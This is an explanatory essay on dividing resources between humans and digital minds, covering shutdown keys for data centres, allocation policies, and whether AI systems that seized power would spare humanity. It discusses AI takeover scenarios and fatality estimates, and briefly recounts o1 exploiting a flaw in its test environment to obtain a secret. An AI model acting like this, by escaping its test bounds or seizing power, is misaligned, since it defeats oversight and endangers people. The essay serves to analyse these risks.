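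Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but ignore resistance that would slow it down, such as protests, new political parties and laws. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

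The Texas protests are the kind of resistance Jedlička has in mind. They succeeded, at least for a few months, in a state that still depended on its residents for votes, taxes and labour. They support his view of the present, but they are little evidence of whether protests would work once a government no longer needed the protesters, the stage that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

Jedlička also warns of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that happens before AI becomes overwhelming, because people fear that it will. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Ownership schemes could suffer in the same way. If citizens came to believe that a future government would cancel their shares, many would sell while they could, and the few remaining owners would be easier to rob.

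### Too much power in too few hands

Human ownership might also leave a few people in control of nearly everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats this as more likely than all humans losing power. By default, only a small fraction of people own much capital, and they would receive most of the income once wages disappeared. Everyone else would depend on them for food and land. A human owner might also choose solar panels over wheat if the panels paid better, so human ownership wouldn't by itself keep fields available for farming.

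The safeguards could make it easier to abuse power. An office that kept the register of data centres, inspected them and controlled their power supply could stop a dangerous digital population within minutes, but it could switch off an opposition party's computers just as easily. Bostrom and Shulman warn that AI could help despots resist overthrow and so reduce their need to satisfy even the elite around them. A ruler with loyal automated police and sole power to shut down the country's data centres would need hardly anyone's consent.

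Dividing control among several people reduces that danger but makes it harder to act in an emergency. Suppose five officials hold keys to the power supply, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupted. The table compares rules for how many keys are needed to cut the power.

| Rule | Chance that corrupt officials can cut the power by themselves | Chance that corrupt officials can block a necessary shutdown |
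|---|---|---|
| Any one key is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five keys | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five keys | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys seems a sensible compromise only if the officials who hold them are independent. If one president appointed all five, or if all five relied on the same AI adviser, a single failure could corrupt the whole group. Parliament, the courts, local governments and the grid's engineers could each choose a keyholder instead. The keyholders would also need separate advisers, and engineers who could cut the power by hand if the software did not carry out their order.

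## Setting aside a fixed share for people

The officials who control the power supply would have to stay honest for as long as digital minds existed. A simpler plan is to divide the world's resources once between people and digital minds, and let each group use its share as it likes. Super-beneficiaries might have the stronger claim to almost all of these resources, but if the total were large enough, people could live very well on the rest.

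### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian who thinks total well-being grows in proportion to resources would rate C about 99.99% as good as B. Someone with ordinary human concerns might rate C at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of its resources would be far more than people have now.

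The case for C is clearest before anyone knows which side will win. Suppose the alternative is a struggle that ends in A or B with equal probability, and each side places no value on the other's victory. The struggle is then worth 50% of a full victory to each side, while C is worth 90% to humans and 99.99% to the other side. Humans would do better to fight only if their chance of winning were above 90%, and the other side only if its chance were above 99.99%.

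C also appeals to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. If she thinks utilitarianism has a 70% chance of being right, B has a 70% chance of being ideal and a 30% chance of being a disaster, whereas C is close to ideal either way.

Once the division has been made, though, digital minds that were certain to win a fight could gain slightly by taking back the last 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom consider this the harder problem, which is why they want a digital majority that is motivated to keep the bargain.

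### How rich the world would have to be

The 90% figure assumes that the total is vast and that extra wealth soon stops mattering much to people. To see how much the figure depends on these assumptions, suppose that every tenfold increase in energy is worth the same to people, starting from the 10^13 watts they use now. People always end up four tenfold steps lower under C than under A. The table shows how serious that loss is for different totals.

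| Energy to be divided | People's energy under A | People's energy under C | Value of C as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth | 2,000 times today's | A fifth of today's | Worse than today |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^13 times today's | 4 × 10^9 times today's | 71% |
| The output of 10^21 stars like the Sun | 4 × 10^34 times today's | 4 × 10^30 times today's | 88% |

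The top row uses Shulman's upper figure for what a civilisation could run on without leaving Earth. In that world, C would be a catastrophe for people, because 0.01% of Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, or 1.8 square metres per person. C therefore makes sense only once most industry is in space.

C looks better if human wants have a ceiling. If nobody could make good use of more than a million times today's energy, people would lose nothing by choosing C over A in the last two rows. But someone who hopes humans will fill the galaxy would lose 99.99% of what she cares about under C, even if her own life was comfortable.

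### Minimum shares

In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three possible minimums, and they think the case for a minimum gets weaker as it gets more generous. The most modest would give everybody access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of developing into something more than human. A larger one would give each person at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. The largest would give present-day humanity control of a significant fraction, such as 10%, of all natural resources and wealth, spread widely among people.

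Giving each of 8.2 billion people a quadrillionth of all resources would use 0.0008% of the total, about a twelfth of the human share under policy C. If 10^21 stars were within reach, each person would get a million of them. A 10% share is a thousand times larger than the share under C, and a utilitarian would have to give up a tenth of everything to provide it. Its main advantage is the power it would give people, who might be able to defend their share if they controlled a tenth of all resources. If they owned nothing and had only been promised a wonderful life, they would depend entirely on whoever provided it.

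Any such rule must also specify who gets a share. Bostrom and Shulman think the dead may have a claim, since people can still carry out their wishes or promote their values. They find it very plausible that past generations should get more than 1% of humanity's allocation, and possible that the dead should be equal beneficiaries. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so equal shares per person would leave the living with less than a tenth of humanity's allocation.

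Future children raise the opposite problem. If every newborn received a quadrillionth of the universe and the human population doubled every 50 years, the shares would add up to the whole universe in about 850 years. So the shares would have to go to the people alive at the time of the division, who could leave them to their descendants. An emulated person who copied herself would likewise have to divide her share with her copies.

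### How little sunlight Earth takes

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a 0.01% share of the Sun's output would be about 220,000 times what Earth receives. Divided equally, that share would give each living person about 4.6 × 10^12 watts, nearly half of what all humanity uses today.

Engineers have imagined collecting almost all of this light with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If the swarm lay inside Earth's orbit and gave off its waste heat evenly, Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation, which crops can't use. To keep sunlight reaching Earth, the swarm's owners would have to leave a gap that followed the planet around its orbit, giving up less than a billionth of the energy they could collect.

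A strict utilitarian might begrudge people even 0.01% of the Sun's output, because that much power could run about 2 × 10^21 human-speed minds at 20 watts each. But the sunlight that reaches Earth is a far smaller share, and many people infer that digital minds would probably grant it.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* that the size of the solar system would not give superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people, a reason to leave Earth alone. He is responding to some enthusiasts for faster AI development who argue that it would. He compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to a small part of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's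 light as about $77 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could earn their sunlight instead. He compares the idea to raising the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. Even if a cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one elsewhere for less. Likewise, people could trade for Earth's sunlight only if they used it to make something that a superintelligent system valued more than whatever it could make from the same light.

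His argument requires at least one system that wants all the light. He expects companies to build one, because a system content with a small solar panel in the woods would earn nothing, and its developer would replace it. A lazy system might also build an ambitious one to do its work. He cites a security test of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, as evidence of where training leads. The program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the secret o1 was looking for. The episode shows that training on difficult problems can make a model persistent, but persisting at one short task is very different from wanting all of a star's output.

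Yudkowsky claims here only that the size of the solar system doesn't help, a narrower conclusion than many of his critics suppose. He argues elsewhere that developers don't know how to make such a system care about people. If a system did care, it wouldn't need a large solar system to provide for them. Eight billion people's bodies use about 800 gigawatts. Even if crops turned only 0.5% of the light they received into food, feeding everybody would take about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

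He is right that an indifferent system has no reason to spare people just because doing so would take few resources. But the small amount does matter to a system that has even a slight reason to spare them.

### Slight kindness, trade and uncertainty

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would hinder AI systems mainly by delaying their industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a year's delay would waste roughly one five-billionth of its remaining light. Redwood Research thinks that even preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that AI systems would eventually control.

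Developers reward their models for helping people, so a system might keep some slight kindness from its training. Humans show that a mind can care a little about creatures that are no use to it. They spend far more than a trillionth of the world's annual output, which is around $100, on protecting wild animals. Arnault has given large sums to charity, but that doesn't mean he would give $77 to a stranger who asked for it.

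Slight kindness might also take a form that people would hate. Someone who felt sorry for fish might breed happier fish instead of giving the existing ones what they want. A system with a trace of concern for humans could similarly replace them with something easier to please. Redwood Research guesses there is an 85% chance that AI systems that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A reader who accepted most of the argument put the chance at no more than 10–15%. Neither figure is based on measurement, and the gap between them reflects how uncertain the question is.

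Someone else might reward AI systems for keeping people alive. Redwood Research mentions that the systems might later meet aliens who care what happened to humanity. It also mentions acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate help each other because each predicts that the other would do the same. These possibilities can't be ruled out, but nobody has evidence that such aliens or trading partners exist, or that they would offer anything for human survival.

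A system might also spare people because it suspected that it was living in a simulation built to test how it treated them. If sparing them took a billionth of its resources, it would be worth doing so long as the chance of losing everything for killing them was above one in a billion. But such tiny probabilities can support almost any conclusion, since the system might find it just as likely that the simulation's builders would punish it for wasting sunlight.

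Even a genuine motive might be too weak. An impatient system that valued each year 5% less than the one before would see a year's delay as a loss of about 5%, and if it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources out of kindness, it wouldn't accept that loss. Large organisations also tend to neglect unimportant goals unrelated to their other work, even when those goals would take few resources, and AI systems might do the same. Redwood Research estimates a chance of around 70% that slight motives exist and are enough.

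Its much gloomier overall guess is that if AI systems seized nearly all power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reason is that a slight preference for keeping people alive wouldn't stop AI systems from killing them to win a conflict. These figures leave out cases in which AI systems gain power through deals that they mostly keep, so they don't apply to a digital population that became dominant through such deals.

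Keeping people alive is also much easier than leaving them Earth. AI systems with a slight preference for human survival might boil the oceans and house people in shelters. They might also scan people's brains and run them as emulations, which Redwood Research thinks could take as little as a trillionth of all resources. A settlement that promised people only survival would permit both.

### The first decades

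All these estimates compare what digital minds would give up by sparing Earth with the resources they might control after centuries of expansion. At the start, nearly everything they could use would be on Earth, and sparing it would mean giving up much of that.

Waste heat gives a rough idea of the difference. Keeping the warming from nuclear power to about 1°C would limit digital minds to energy equal to about 1% of incoming sunlight, instead of Shulman's 5% or 10%. Until industry moved into space, protecting the climate would therefore deprive digital minds of 80–90% of the energy they could otherwise have. An energy supply that started at today's level and doubled every month would reach the 1% limit in under eight months.

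Competition would make sparing land for people an even greater sacrifice. Suppose two lineages of digital minds are equally rich and both double their wealth every month. If one stops expanding for a month to spare farmland, its share of their combined wealth falls from half to a third. If it stops for a year, its share falls to about one part in 4,000. The delay would hardly reduce the resources that all digital minds eventually controlled, but it could ruin the lineage that accepted it. An enforceable agreement to wait would solve this if it covered every lineage.

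Patient digital minds would find it easier to agree to this. Bostrom and Shulman point out that total utilitarianism values well-being equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Digital minds who held that view could take most of their share in distant galaxies in the far future, and leave Earth to people for as long as people had nothing else.

Applying a fixed percentage from the beginning would be dangerous. While the economy was confined to Earth, a settlement would have to guarantee people particular things, such as farmland, fresh water and a limit on waste heat. People could also receive a percentage of the resources in space once there was enough industry there to make it worth having.

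### Dividing the land

Digital minds might not want most of Earth's surface. Hanson told MIT IDE that ems would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the planet to humans, "at least for a while". Fast minds have a good reason to live close together, because a message takes at least ten milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a site 1,000 kilometres away and back, which would feel like ten seconds to an em running at 1,000 times human speed.

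The cities would be small, but powering them might take a lot of land. A billion ems at that speed would use as much power as a trillion human-speed minds. Even at 20 watts a mind, that would require 400,000 square kilometres of solar panels in the desert. Whether people kept the rest of Earth would depend on where the ems put the panels. The arrangement might also end with the em era, after a year or two.

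A more formal arrangement would use property law to separate the two populations. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, which Tegmark calls a libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligent systems live together in peace because they respect each other's property.

Such a world could include zones where only humans may own land, like the reservation Korinek and Stiglitz suggested. A tenant would be much safer there, because her landlord could sell only to another human. Human investors could still buy up the land, so the zone might also need limits on how much one person could own.

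Hanson advises letting digital minds live and trade among people, which counts against separate zones. A border would also make it easy to single people out. The Cherokees and the Māori lost most of their land despite their treaties. A border can't keep out heat or polluted air, so people would need some say in what happened outside their zone.

### Space and the treaty of 1967

Giving people Earth and digital minds everything else might seem natural, since machines don't need air or soil and there is far more sunlight in space. Many people would also refuse to trade Earth for a larger share elsewhere. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *On Eating the Sun*, one reader argued that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies, and that many would want children. The reader concluded that any even vaguely democratic government would probably refuse to let anyone dismantle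 the Sun.

Existing law doesn't provide for a division like this. The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967. According to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for outer space, the treaty's main principles include that all states may explore and use space, that they should do so for the benefit of all countries, and that none may claim any part of it, including the Moon, as national territory. But the treaty doesn't give anyone a share of the Moon's minerals or limit how much sunlight one party may collect.

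The Outer Space Treaty describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind", and people might cite that phrase to claim a share for humans. The treaty's drafters were not thinking of digital minds, which could answer that nobody had consulted them. The treaty binds states, so it would also be hard to enforce against a digital population that had left Earth and no longer answered to any government.

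If people kept only Earth, their share of the total economy would shrink every year. Suppose digital minds begin with an economy in space that is 1% the size of Earth's and doubles annually, while limits on waste heat stop Earth's economy from growing. The space economy would match Earth's in less than seven years. After 20 years, it would be about 10,000 times larger, and people would hold roughly 0.01% of the total, the share policy C gives them. Under C, their wealth would keep growing with the total. With only Earth, they would be no richer than when they started, and their share would fall by a factor of about 1,000 over the next ten years.

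Bostrom and Shulman think a race of this kind is more likely than an early attack, which would seriously harm both sides. Once one side was overwhelmingly stronger, it could make demands at little risk to itself. Space would also be a convenient place from which to threaten people. According to Wikipedia's *Outer Space Treaty*, the agreement doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, so it might still allow an attacker to drop heavy objects on cities from space.

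People would therefore need a share of the growing industry in space from the start, even if few ever left Earth. A reserve of untouched asteroids wouldn't be enough, because it would produce nothing while the other side's factories multiplied. Since most people would stay on Earth, machines would have to mine the asteroids, build on them and defend them, and people would have to be able to trust those machines from hundreds of millions of kilometres away. A treaty bot could check that each side kept to its part, but it would need enough force of its own to stop the stronger side from ignoring it.
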